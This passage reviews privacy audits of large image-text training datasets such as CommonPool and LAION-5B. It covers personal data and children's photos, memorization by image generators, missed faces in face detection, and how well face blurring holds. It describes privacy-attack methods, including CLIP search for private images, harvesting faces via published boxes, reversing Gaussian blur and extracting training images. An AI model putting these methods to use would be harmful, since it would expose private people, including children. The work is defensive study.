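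Because the sample is a thousandth of the pool, 168 résumés suggest about 168,000 in total. The standard error of a count like this is roughly its square root, here 13, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, which gives 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues widened the interval to between 136,000 and 200,000 because they were making several estimates, which raises the chance that at least one is wrong.

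They describe even this as a lower bound. The 168 exclude anyone with a genuine résumé but no public profile. A separate search of the captions produced about 14,000 more candidates, too many to check. If 1% of those were genuine, the count would nearly double. However, the estimate counts images rather than people, and 20 of the 168 résumés were duplicated across image-hosting sites.

Most of the 168 documents included contact details. Postal addresses appeared on 112, of which 11 were explicitly home addresses and six were workplaces. Many documents also had a photo of the applicant or a date and place of birth. Some listed a passport or driving licence number, religion, marital status, disability or criminal record. A few contained information about other people, such as referees' contact details, the name of the applicant's father or the children's dates of birth.

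People post résumés for strangers to read, so including a job title is arguably harmless, but including a child's date of birth is less clearly so. It is also unclear whether the applicants posted these copies themselves. The domains of Bing, Pinterest and the slide-sharing site SlideShare supplied 134 of the 168 images. Bing stores copies of pictures from other sites, and Pinterest users often repost images they did not make. The Internet Archive had records of 70 of the 168 links, mostly from before 2022, when few people would have expected a résumé to be used to train an image generator.

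Captions can also contain sensitive information. Hong and colleagues found 142 image-caption pairs that included someone's full name along with their sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and all but three of the images showed a face. Many of those named were public figures, but one was a high-school student at a queer event who had given an interview to a news site and sent in the photo. The student probably agreed to appear in the article, but that doesn't mean they agreed to be in a training set.

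### Children

Hong and colleagues searched by keyword and found children's birth certificates and passports, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles and blogs, and the parents may have agreed to their publication there.

The auditors also tried to measure how much of the pool came from websites for children. They first looked at sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as safe for kids. Those sites supplied about 12,700 pairs in the sample, but the images were mostly of toys and cartoons, and a third came from a forum for radio-controlled models. They then looked at sites in industry programmes for complying with COPPA, the US law on collecting personal information from children under 13. The sites supplied 315 pairs, of which 14 showed a child's face, 20 showed an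 adult's and 14 included a name.

From the 315 pairs, Hong and colleagues estimate that the full pool contains 272,000 to 358,000 pairs from these sites. That range includes pairs that don't show children. Scaling up the 14 children's faces gives only about 14,000 images. This is a poor guide to the number in the whole pool, because it leaves out the family blogs, school pages and photo-sharing sites where photos of children are more common.

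Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, searched LAION-5B for such photos. It reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian children in June 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024) and 190 of Australian children in July (Human Rights Watch, *Australia*, 2024). Each investigation covered less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 of its 5.85 billion pairs. Unlike the results of the CommonPool audit, these counts can't be used to estimate a total for the whole dataset. If 170 in 5,850 were typical, LAION-5B would contain at least 170 million photos of Brazilian children, which is not believable. The investigators must have looked where they expected to find such photos. The counts are therefore minimums, and they are less informative than the cases the investigators describe.

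One photo from Perth shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption includes their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool. Human Rights Watch found no other information about them online. A Brazilian photo shows a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the data inside the image file include both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. The dataset also contains a frame from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams, even though its maker had marked the video "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results.

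LAION confirmed that the dataset contained the photos and agreed to remove them. In September, Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) reported that the reissued dataset no longer contained the photos of the 720 children, 362 from Australia and 358 from Brazil.

Human Rights Watch also argues that photos of real children help image generators produce convincing fakes of other children. At least 85 girls in Brazil said classmates had used AI tools to turn the girls' social media photos into sexual images, and about 50 girls in Melbourne reported similar abuse. A model trained on photos of many children plausibly draws children better, but these abusers started with photos from the girls' own profiles, and Human Rights Watch did not test how much the LAION photos contributed.

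Human Rights Watch returned to the subject in July 2026, after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, advised schools to review how they share pictures. According to its *Australia School Photos Scraped for AI-Fueled Image Misuse* (2026), eSafety received more than 100 reports between January and March about anonymous accounts targeting schools and their staff. The people behind the accounts had misused images from official school websites and social media pages. eSafety's *School photo posts vulnerable to emerging AI threat* also mentions a significant number of recent cases of AI-generated sexual images of children in school settings. These reports are evidence that school photos can lead to harm, but not that the datasets caused it, because people can copy pictures directly from a school's website.

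The most serious finding about children in these datasets is still the sexual abuse material that Thiel identified in LAION-5B in 2023.

### Locations stored in image files

Image files can contain information that is not visible in the picture. Cameras and phones add Exif tags, which record details such as the time, the camera model and sometimes the latitude and longitude. Many people do not realise that they share this information when they upload a photo. CommonPool's download script extracts the tags from every image and saves them.

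Hong and colleagues found location tags on about 102,000 images in their sample. The script had garbled the contents, so they extracted the tags again for 5,000 of these images. Of those, 28.6% had precise coordinates, and about 6% of the images with coordinates also had a full name in another tag. Scaled up to the whole pool, that is roughly 29 million photos with precise coordinates, including about 1.7 million with a full name. The numbers were probably higher when the builders collected the images, because the sample excludes pictures that had gone offline by 2025.

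The names often identify the photographer rather than the person in the picture, because they are typically in the tags for the camera's owner or the artist. Some of these tags named a company or a photography studio instead. Family photos are riskier, since a picture that a parent took at home could include both the parent's name and the location of the house.

### Pregnancy ultrasounds in LAION-400M

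Lohanimit, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy in Image Datasets*, searched LAION-400M for pregnancy ultrasounds. People often share these scans themselves, and the scans may show the patient's name, the hospital and the date.

The team trained a classifier on CLIP embeddings of example pictures, half of them pregnancy ultrasounds. In a test, it missed 4% of the ultrasounds and wrongly accepted 1.4% of the other pictures. The classifier flagged only 1,364 images in LAION-400M, whereas the test's error rate would have produced more than five million false alarms, but the test included many deliberately difficult pictures, such as other kinds of ultrasound. After removing duplicates with software and checking the rest by hand, the team had 833 unique images.

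Some of the 833 images are not private, such as stock photos, book covers and pictures of ultrasound machines. The largest group the team could identify was 120 images of expectant parents, many of them holding a scan. Another 67 were baby shower invitations, which tend to list names, an address, a date and a phone number together.

Lohanimit and colleagues used text recognition and Presidio to search the images for names, locations, dates and phone numbers. They found at least one of these in 191 images (23%), more than one type in 86, and all four in 18. The abstract mentions "thousands" of items of private information, but the study's table lists 1,193, or 677 without duplicates.

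They also read 200 of the images themselves to measure the software's precision (the share of its findings that were correct) and recall (the share of all real items that it found). Multiplying the software's count by its precision gives the number of real items it found, and dividing that by its recall gives an estimate of the true total.

| Type of information | Software's count | Precision | Recall | Estimated true number |
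|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 228 | 62% | 35% | 400 |
| Location | 120 | 50% | 67% | 90 |
| Date or time | 299 | 70% | 60% | 350 |
| Phone number | 30 | 58% | 70% | 25 |

The software therefore probably undercounted names and dates but overcounted locations and phone numbers. It missed almost two thirds of the names, so a dataset cleaned with such a tool could still contain many names.

A few ordinary details can be enough to re-identify someone. Lohanimit and colleagues cite a calculation by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney in 2000 that gender, date of birth and postal code together single out 87% of people in the United States.

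### How datasets make scattered pictures easier to find

Before the crawl, many of these pictures were public but hard to find. Legal scholars call the protection this gave people practical obscurity. The boys in Perth had it while their photo was on a web page that few people visited, but in LAION-5B their names were in a table that anyone could download and search. Hong and colleagues argue that gathering such information in one place is itself a loss of privacy, even if every item was already public.

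LAION says the problem lies with the websites. It told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet, and that doing so was the best protection. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators replied that they "are not hosting any of these images". LAION is right that deleting a link leaves the picture online. But its advice only works if people know where the picture is and can remove every copy, and it does nothing about copies others have already downloaded.

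A website can also restrict access after a dataset comes out. One site supplied 0.4% of the pairs in the CommonPool sample, which suggests about 50 million in the full pool. When Hong and colleagues tried to download its images in April 2025, every link failed, and the site now shows a login page. They could not tell whether the login page was already there when the builders collected the images. Either way, the public table still includes the captions and links.

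CLIP embeddings let people find images that have no useful caption. The searcher types a description or supplies a picture, and software ranks the dataset's images by similarity to it. Lohanimit and colleagues tested this method on ultrasounds before choosing their classifier. They ran one test with 100 written descriptions and another with 22 example pictures, accepting any image whose similarity to at least one of these exceeded a threshold. The method classified 83% of the test images correctly with descriptions and 77% with pictures, compared with 97% for the trained classifier.

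The simple search made mistakes because CLIP also places photos of babies and pregnant women close to ultrasounds. These mistakes are a problem for a researcher who wants an accurate count, but a snooper who needs only a few good matches can pick them out of the top results. The classifier took more work, but it needed only public embeddings and a few thousand example pictures. Lohanimit and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to find private information and harm people.

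LAION-5B's creators offered a public search tool called CLIP retrieval and argued that it would help people find their own pictures and ask to have them removed. It could do that, but it works equally well for finding other people's pictures. The website is no longer available, though anyone can still run the code on their own computer.

CommonPool's published face boxes create a similar problem. They mark where the download script should blur, but a user can also crop out the contents of each box to build a collection of faces. Such a collection can be used for face recognition, as Clearview AI showed by building a face-recognition database from photos it scraped from social media.

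### Images that models memorize

A model can expose personal information even to people who never see its training data. Researchers call it memorization when a model stores enough of an image to reproduce a close copy, and extraction when someone recovers that copy. Most of the evidence concerns diffusion models, the usual type of image generator. In training, software adds noise to pictures and the model learns to remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a written prompt. The result is normally a new picture, but it can be almost identical to a training image.

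In 2022, Somepalli and colleagues compared generated pictures with training images and found that Stable Diffusion could copy its training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues tried to recover specific images by giving Stable Diffusion captions from its training set, choosing those whose images appeared there many times. Hong and colleagues note that both Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen could produce nearly identical copies of training images in response to such captions.

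Carlini and colleagues extracted far more from small models, recovering 1,280 of the 50,000 training images (about 2.6%) in CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles. According to *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026), this attack required a training set that the researchers could search and several models trained on different parts of it. An outsider has neither for most commercial generators, so the 2.6% can't be applied to them.

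In a 2023 follow-up, Somepalli and colleagues found that the text used in training contributed to memorization about as much as duplicate images did. Copying was common in models that generate images from text, but much rarer in models that work without it. Models without prompts are also harder to attack, because an attacker can't use a caption to steer them towards a particular picture. A photo that appears only once in the training data may therefore still be copied if the model learned it together with a caption.

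Later attacks needed less computation. Webster (2023) extracted memorized pictures that text-to-image models can produce in a single step of noise removal. This took orders of magnitude less computation than generating hundreds of full images per prompt, but the method still began with known captions. Hong and colleagues also cite work from 2024 in which researchers recovered training images without the captions after training Stable Diffusion further. Such training can increase leakage, which matters because many users adapt published models.

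Extracting an image requires its caption, which limits the practical danger. Someone who has a caption from LAION-5B also has the link to the image and can open it. Extraction adds a risk mainly when the image is no longer online, or when the caption is something a stranger might type anyway, such as a person's name.

These results help settle part of a dispute between Human Rights Watch and LAION. Human Rights Watch wrote that models trained on LAION-5B can reproduce identical copies of their training material, while LAION disputed that they could reproduce personal data verbatim. The experiments show that near-exact copying happens. But the attack on Stable Diffusion concentrated on images with many duplicates, whereas many of the children's photos had been seen by few people and did not turn up in web searches. A model may have memorized one of those photos, but neither side has shown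 whether any model did.

Duplicates are common among personal pictures too. Lohanimit and colleagues count 531 duplicates (39%) among the 1,364 images that their classifier flagged. Because CommonPool can include the same image from different web addresses, a résumé posted on several hosting sites can appear several times in the training data.

Models that do not generate pictures can also reveal information about their training data. *Does CLIP Know My Face?* (Hintersdorf et al., 2022) describes a test in which a CLIP model is given several photos of a person and must match each one to a name from a long list. If it repeatedly picks the correct name, the training data probably included captioned photos of that person. The tester must already have the person's name and photos, so the method can show whether someone was in the dataset but cannot recover pictures from it.

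Image-only models can also retain details of individual pictures. In *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), Meehan and colleagues gave self-supervised models a piece of background from a training photo, such as a patch of water, and tried to work out the main object from the embedding. Since a boat is a good guess for a patch of water even without memorization, they compared the result with that of a second model that had not trained on the photo. If the first model's embedding allowed a much better guess, they attributed the difference to memorization. Leaving out captions removes one source of names but does not prevent a model from memorizing pictures.

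Extraction rates also understate how much a model has memorized. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that a successful extraction proves memorization, but a failed one may only mean the attack was too weak. Models reproduce some memorized material every time and some only occasionally, so the result depends on the number of attempts. The paper cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, but those figures are for text and do not apply to images.

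Deleting a picture from a dataset has no effect on models already trained on it. Removing personal information before training is more useful, but a 2025 study by Borkar and colleagues, cited by Hong and colleagues, found that removing some of it from a language model's training data can lead the model to memorize more of what is left.

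## How faces are detected, and which ones are missed

CommonPool's download script blurs only the areas inside bounding boxes that a face detector recorded, so any face the detector missed stays visible.

### From an image to scored boxes

*Sample and Computation Redistribution for Efficient Face Detection* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) introduced SCRFD, the detector that CommonPool's builders chose. SCRFD starts from a fixed set of squares, called anchors, laid over the image in a regular grid. Every eighth pixel in each direction has one anchor 16 pixels wide and one 32 pixels wide, every sixteenth has one of 64 and one of 128, and every thirty-second has one of 256 and one of 512. An image of 640 by 640 pixels gets 16,800 anchors.

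A neural network gives each square a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain a face, and computes how to move and stretch the square to fit the face more tightly. Several squares usually land on the same face, so the software keeps the box with the highest score and drops others that overlap it heavily. The network learned from WIDER FACE, a collection of 32,203 photos of parades, concerts, sports events and the like, in which people had marked 393,703 faces.

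Researchers usually judge a box by comparing it with one that a person drew:

intersection over union = area where the two boxes overlap / total area they cover

Two squares 10 pixels wide, one shifted sideways by 5 pixels, overlap in 50 square pixels and together cover 150. Dividing the overlap by the total area covered gives one third. A common rule accepts a box if this ratio is at least 0.5.

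The user must also choose a threshold, the score below which the software discards a box. This choice trades recall against precision, because a lower threshold finds more of the real faces but also lets in more false alarms. Suppose the detector scores the four faces in a photo at 0.92, 0.55, 0.34 and 0.18, a clock at 0.31 and a doorknob at 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, it finds two of the four faces and has no false alarms. A threshold of 0.3 adds the third face and the clock, so recall and precision are both 75%. With a threshold of 0.1, it finds all four faces, but two of its six boxes are wrong.

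The best threshold depends on what the boxes are for. Guo and colleagues write that detectors in practical use need a precision above 98% to avoid frequent false alarms. On the hardest WIDER FACE test, they measured an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 0.814 for TinaFace, an earlier detector. The score fell to 0.539 when they counted only the range in which precision stayed above 98%. Since precision is almost 1 throughout that range, TinaFace would find only about 54% of the faces at such a strict setting.

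For blurring, the priorities are reversed, because a missed face leaves a person exposed, while a false alarm only blurs an object such as a clock. Gadre and colleagues make the same point about CommonPool, and Google had come to the same conclusion earlier with Street View, its collection of street-level photos. In 2009, Andrea Frome and colleagues at Google described a system that accepted many false alarms to find more faces, then used a second stage to remove some of them. In test images, it adequately blurred more than 89% of faces and 94% to 96% of number plates.

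### How CommonPool's builders set the detector

Gadre and colleagues used SCRFD-10G, the second largest of four versions, with a threshold of 0.3, the default in SCRFD's own code for drawing boxes on pictures. They found that this threshold worked well on their data but give no results for other values, so it is unclear how many more faces the detector would have found at 0.2. Because the software discarded boxes below the threshold, a user who wants a lower, more cautious threshold has to run a detector again.

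The size of the images probably matters more. To save computing time, the builders padded each image to a square and shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels before running the detector. A face 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image, the largest size stored, therefore shrinks to

20 × 224 / 512 = 8.75 pixels,

or about 9, which is little more than half the width of SCRFD's smallest anchor. The detector can adjust an anchor to fit a smaller face, but 9 pixels leave little to recognise. The stored image still shows the face at 20 pixels, and the original on the web may be larger.

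Guo and colleagues designed SCRFD for images 640 pixels wide. At that size, the 10G version has an average precision of 95.2% on the easy WIDER FACE test, 93.9% on the medium one and 83.1% on the hard one. They did not test it at 224 pixels, but they did test another detector, TinaFace, at two sizes. Its average precision on the hard test was 91.4% at roughly the photos' original size and 81.4% at 640 pixels. At 640 pixels, 79% of the faces in that test are less than 32 pixels wide, and at 224 pixels those faces would be less than about 11 pixels wide.

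Shrinking should harm face detection less in most web images than in WIDER FACE, because WIDER FACE contains many crowds. Many CommonPool images were already only about 224 pixels wide, so the builders' shrinking made no difference to them. The additional missed faces are concentrated in larger pictures with small faces, such as street scenes, class photos and screenshots.

The saving in computing time was modest by the standards of the project. SCRFD-10G takes 4.9 milliseconds to process a 640 by 480 pixel image on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. A 512 by 512 pixel image is slightly smaller, so searching all 16.8 billion downloaded images at their stored size would have taken about 23,000 hours on one such card, not counting loading time. Training a single model at the largest scale of the contest took Gadre and colleagues 81 hours on 512 graphics processors, or about 41,000 processor-hours.

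### How many faces the detector missed

Gadre and colleagues tested the detector on 3,293 random images from CommonPool and compared it with Rekognition, a commercial service from Amazon. A person checked each result, and an image counted as a success if the detector had found every clearly visible human face in it. Cartoon faces did not count as human faces. The counts in the first three rows of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

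| | SCRFD-10G | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Images with real faces, all found | 478 | 495 |
| Images with real faces, not all found | 50 | 33 |
| Images without real faces, wrongly marked | 152 | 80 |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |

This way of counting is strict about group photos, because one missed face makes the whole image a failure. But it is lenient about small or blurry faces, which may not be "clearly visible", and about badly fitting boxes, because the team did not draw its own boxes for comparison.

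With a recall of 90.53%, face detection still failed on 50 images, or 1.5% of those tested. If that rate holds across the full pool, about 190 million images have at least one clearly visible face left unblurred. This estimate is rough because it is based on so few failures, and anything from about 140 million to 250 million would fit the result.

Hong and colleagues later ran Rekognition on a larger sample, 100,000 random images from CommonPool, and compared the results with the published boxes. SCRFD had marked faces in about 25,000 of the images and Rekognition in about 19,000. SCRFD's higher number probably includes many false alarms, given its lower precision in the builders' test.

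In about 3,000 images, Rekognition found more faces than SCRFD, and in 1,445 of those SCRFD had found none. The auditors looked at all 1,445. They saw real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face at all in 234. Scaling up the 854 gives

854 / 100,000 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million images.

The auditors' 95% confidence interval runs from 100 million to 119 million.

This estimate is a lower bound, because the check could not find faces that both detectors missed. Rekognition failed on 6% of the images with faces in the builders' test. The estimate also leaves out about 1,500 other images in which SCRFD found some faces but Rekognition found more. If 59% of those contained a real missed face, the same share as among the 1,445, the total would roughly double to 230 million. That agrees with the builders' test, which counted photos with only some of the faces missed. All of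 these figures count images, so a photo with ten unblurred people counts once.

Most of the missed faces are small. In the majority of the 854 images, the box Rekognition drew covered less than 400 square pixels, the area of a 20-by-20-pixel square. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a face alone may be hard to identify, though they also found many high-quality faces among those missed.

A tiny face can still identify a person if other information appears with it. Of the 854 images, 155 had a location in the picture or caption and 52 had a name. Some were screenshots showing an unblurred profile picture with the user's full name. Forty-eight images clearly showed a child under 13, though these groups may overlap. At these rates, the full pool would contain nearly 7 million images with an unblurred face and a name, and about 6 million with the unblurred face of a young child.

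The auditors came across the same problem among the pairs that combined a full name with a sensitive trait such as religion. Of the 139 that showed a face, 20 (14%) had no box. The failure rate in the builders' test was 9.5%, but with only 139 images the difference could be chance.

### Whose faces detectors miss

A detector that misses one face in ten may miss some groups of people much more often than others. To look for such differences in CommonPool, Hong and colleagues took 800 images that each contained a single human face, 400 in which SCRFD had detected the face and 400 in which it had not. On average, the missed faces had bounding boxes less than a third as large, and the pixels were 18% darker. Rekognition estimated an average age of 26 for the missed faces and 34 for the detected faces. It classed 33% of the missed faces as female, compared with 42% of the detected faces.

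These differences are larger than chance would explain, but they do not show that SCRFD discriminates by skin colour or age. Dark pixels can come from dark skin, a dim room or a photo taken at night. The ages and genders are estimates from software with known biases, and are probably less accurate for small faces. The auditors did not compare faces of the same size, so if young people appear more often in the background of group photos, size alone could explain why SCRFD missed them. Rekognition also chose the faces for the comparison, so if both detectors tend to miss the same group of people, that group will be missing from the 400 undetected faces.

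Gadre and colleagues had tested SCRFD for bias themselves on FairFace, a set of photos labelled by ethnicity, sex and age. SCRFD found the central face in every image they tested. This is reassuring for large, clear portraits, which make up nearly all of FairFace. Its images are close crops of single faces, so the face is still large when the image is shrunk to 224 pixels. Because SCRFD scored 100% for every group, the test also can't show which group's faces it would miss first on a harder task. The faces that SCRFD missed in CommonPool were mostly small, and the FairFace test doesn't measure how well it detects those.

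Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, tested three commercial face detectors, including Rekognition, and three academic ones on deliberately damaged images. They took 66,662 pictures from four datasets and made 75 versions of each, with blur, noise, snow, pixelation and other defects at different strengths, for a total of about five million images.

In the dataset with skin type labels, image damage affected results more for people with darker skin than for those with lighter skin, for all six detectors. The gap disappeared in dim light, perhaps because faces of every skin type are harder to find in it. Results were always less stable for the oldest people than for the middle-aged. Men fared worse than women in 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and dataset. This surprised the team because earlier work on face recognition had found biases against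 women. They suggest that hair may make women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this. The commercial detectors were no fairer overall than the academic ones.

Dooley and colleagues treated each detector's result on the undamaged picture as correct and measured how much the damage changed it. The study therefore did not measure how many faces the detectors missed in ordinary photos. SCRFD was not among the six detectors tested, but the results are still relevant to CommonPool because web images are often blurred, compressed or badly lit.

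A newer dataset allows a direct comparison of recall between groups. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled the faces in 16,256 images from WIDER FACE by perceived ethnicity and sex. About 71% of the labels are for White people. The researchers trained the YOLOv5 detector on these images and found that it detected Black people's faces notably less well than others. They then retrained it several times, each time leaving out one group, and measured disparity as the standard deviation of recall across groups. Leaving out Black people increased the disparity more than leaving out any other ethnic group, which suggests that the choice of training photos contributes to the problem.

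One person assigned all the labels by appearance and may have made mistakes. Moussi and colleagues also removed every image with a very small, very blurred or almost hidden face, because such faces might be more common in photos of one group and distort the comparison. This was sensible, but their limit for "very small" was 0.15% of the image, or 393 square pixels in a 512 by 512 picture. Most of CommonPool's missed faces are below almost exactly that size, so the dataset leaves out the small faces that account for most of the misses.

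According to Moussi and colleagues, earlier studies differ on whether face detection works better for men or women, but consistently find that it works less well for people with darker skin. SCRFD probably has the same weakness, though nobody has measured it at CommonPool's settings. Testing this would require a random sample of CommonPool images in which people had marked every face, including small ones, and recorded its size and the person's apparent demographic group.

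The effect of age is harder to judge, because the studies compare different age groups. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* found problems with detecting older people, while the faces missed in CommonPool looked younger than average. *InfantFace* (2026) tested three general detectors on pictures of newborns in hospital, counting a box as correct if its intersection over union was at least 0.5. SCRFD had an average precision of 0.81 on these pictures, compared with 0.87 to 1.00 on four sets of ordinary photos. MTCNN, an older detector, scored 0.54 on the newborns. Hospital pictures also differ from ordinary photos in other ways, so age may not be the only reason for the drop.

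### What other detectors achieve

Some detectors perform more evenly across groups. In *The Visual Experience Dataset*, Greene, Balas and colleagues (2024) had to blur bystanders in more than 240 hours of video that volunteers recorded with head-mounted cameras. They compared several leading detectors and found that most did worse on faces that were not white or not adult. They chose RetinaFace, which stayed accurate across age and race and when people wore face masks. It found more than 87% of the faces in about 3,000 of the most difficult cases, and more than 99% in 150 typical frames.

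The second figure comes from a small sample, and Greene and colleagues do not give separate results for each group. They also made the task easier for the detector than CommonPool's builders did. They halved the width and height of each frame to save time, but the resulting 1,024 by 768 images still had almost 16 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 image.

Crowds are still difficult for face detectors. *Face Density as a Proxy for Data Complexity* (2026) describes a test in which RetinaFace, MTCNN and a general object detector counted the people in photos. All three had larger average errors in photos with more faces. Some of this is arithmetic, since a detector that misses a tenth of faces will be off by one in a group of ten and by five in a group of fifty. But faces in a large crowd also tend to be smaller and partly hidden by other people.

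Developers still test new detectors mainly on WIDER FACE. *Weave Mamba Fusion* (2026) describes WeaveFace, a detector trained on images of 640 by 640 pixels, the same size Guo and colleagues used for SCRFD five years earlier. WIDER FACE has no labels for ethnicity, sex or age, so a higher score on it does not show whether a detector has improved for everyone. Dataset builders who choose a detector by that score would need to test it separately on different groups, using images of the size they plan to search.

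## How blurring hides a face, how well it holds, and what it costs in accuracy

After a detector marks a face, other software changes the pixels in that area to make the person unrecognisable. The method affects how much of the face an attacker can recover and how well models learn from the altered pictures. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects for four common methods.

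### Four ways to hide a face

Gaussian blur, the most common method, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve, so nearer pixels count more. A larger radius spreads the average over a wider area. Pixelization divides the face into blocks and fills each block with its average colour. DP-Pix pixelizes the face, adds random noise to each block's colour, and then blurs the result to soften its appearance. DP stands for differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what published data can reveal about any one person. The simplest method blacks out the face. Mahloujifar and colleagues call this cropping, although the picture keeps its size.

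All four methods use a mask *M*, a grid the size of the image *X* with a 1 at every pixel in the face area and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two grids pixel by pixel.

| Method | Resulting image |
|---|---|
| Blacking out | *X* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + 0 ⊙ *M* |
| Gaussian blur | *X* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + (*X* ∗ *G*) ⊙ *M* |
| Pixelization | *X* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + *P* ⊙ *M* |
| DP-Pix | *X* ⊙ (1 − *M*) + (*P* + *N*) ⊙ *M* |

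The first term keeps everything outside the face, and the second fills in the face area. *X* ∗ *G* is the image after averaging with the bell-curve weights *G*, *P* is the pixelized image, and *N* is the noise, with one random value per block.

### Why a blur can be undone and an average cannot

Suppose a row of four pixels has the brightness values 20, 100, 40 and 80. A simple blur gives each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, and a pixel at the end of the row counts itself as its missing neighbour. The result is 40, 65, 65 and 70. The original pattern is no longer visible, but anyone who knows the rule can write down four equations for the four original values:

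¾*a* + ¼*b* = 40

¼*a* + ½*b* + ¼*c* = 65

¼*b* + ½*c* + ¼*d* = 65

¼*c* + ¾*d* = 70

The only solution is 20, 100, 40 and 80, so the blur spread each pixel's information over its neighbours without removing any.

Pixelizing the same row into two blocks gives 60, 60, 60 and 60, because 20 and 100 have the same average as 40 and 80. Many other rows, such as 100, 20, 80 and 40, would give the same result, so no calculation can recover the original. DP-Pix might turn the four values into 57, 57, 64 and 64, which also hides the true averages. Blacking out the row replaces all four values with zeros.

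Blurring software usually rounds its results, which loses some information. If it stored the first value as 41 instead of 40, the equations would give 21.75, 98.75, 40.75 and 79.75, which are still close to the original values. A wider blur magnifies rounding errors much more, so it is harder to undo.

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove the general versions of these statements. Exact Gaussian blur leaves the pictures of any two people as statistically distinguishable as before. Blacking out the whole picture makes them identical. Pixelization never makes them easier to tell apart, and usually makes them harder to tell apart.

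### The blur used for ImageNet and CommonPool

CommonPool's download script follows the face-blurring method that Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) developed in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*. It enlarges each face's bounding box on every side by a tenth of the box's diagonal, then blurs a copy of the image using a radius of one tenth of the longest diagonal among the face boxes. It also blurs a mask of the enlarged boxes and uses it to combine the original image with the blurred copy, so that the picture changes gradually from sharp to blurred.

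For example, a box of 60 by 80 pixels has a diagonal of 100 pixels, so it grows to 80 by 100 and the blur radius is 10 pixels. A smaller face in the same photo gets the same radius, so it is blurred more strongly for its size.

### Testing whether the blur holds

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested two kinds of attack. In a reversal attack, the attacker tries to reconstruct the hidden content by searching for a picture that would look like the published one after the same obfuscation. Very different pictures rarely look the same after blurring. The search fails against pixelization because pixelizing a pixelized picture again changes nothing, so the published picture is already a perfect match.

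In a discrimination attack, the attacker trains a classifier on obfuscated pictures whose content they know, then uses it to choose the most likely answer for a new picture from a fixed list, without reconstructing the picture.

The team did not want to identify real people, so they measured success mainly on photos of single digits from house numbers. They took a model that read 94.5% of the original digits correctly and tested it on the obfuscated and reconstructed ones. The table gives the percentage it read correctly. Grid sizes are the number of blocks across the whole hidden area, so 1 × 1 means a single average colour.

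| Obfuscation | Before reversal | After reversal | Classifier trained on obfuscated digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, ImageNet setting | 56.8 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Gaussian blur, larger radius | 29.6 | 55.4 | 72.0 |
| Pixelization, 4 × 4 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 55.1 |
| Pixelization, 2 × 2 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Pixelization, 1 × 1 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.6 |
| DP-Pix, 4 × 4 | 21.1 | 25.9 | 49.2 |
| DP-Pix, 2 × 2 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 12.9 |

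Reversing the ImageNet blur undid most of its effect. Increasing the radius from a tenth to a seventh of the diagonal helped, but the model could still read more than half of the digits after reversal. Attempts to reverse pixelization did not improve the model's score. A model that learned essentially nothing from the picture would score about 20%, above the 10% expected from random guessing, probably because some digits are more common than others in house numbers.

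The discrimination results are less favourable to pixelization. A trained classifier could still read 55% of house-number digits reduced to 4 × 4 blocks, and 84% of the neater handwritten digits in another dataset. It identified 22% of the handwritten digits even when each was reduced to a single average colour, about twice the rate of guessing, presumably because a 1 uses less ink than an 8. Adding noise made little difference at 4 × 4, perhaps because the team added so little.

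On a sample of 400 licence plates, software read 35% of the characters through the blur and 88% after the blur was reversed. With 4 × 4 pixelization, it read about 25% both before and after attempted reversal. It got about 22% right even when the whole plate was one colour, possibly because it had learned the fixed layout of European plates. The team used a much smaller blur radius here, a fiftieth of the plate's diagonal, though each character is also much smaller than the plate.

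These tests assume an attacker who knows the exact blurring code, its settings and the area it changed. This is realistic for CommonPool, because the code and the face boxes are public. But an attacker could more easily turn off CommonPool's blurring and download the original from its link. Reversal matters more for datasets that distribute the blurred pictures themselves, and for CommonPool images whose originals have disappeared from the web. Shrinking a blurred picture or saving it as a compressed JPEG would also remove detail, but the tests do not measure how much harder this makes reversal.

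Digits are also an imperfect substitute for faces. There are only ten, and a rough outline is enough to tell most of them apart, while recognising one person among thousands takes finer detail. Mahloujifar and colleagues reversed the blur on some face photos, but they did not measure whether anyone could identify the people. The discrimination attack requires labelled examples, which are easy to get for a celebrity but much harder for a private person.

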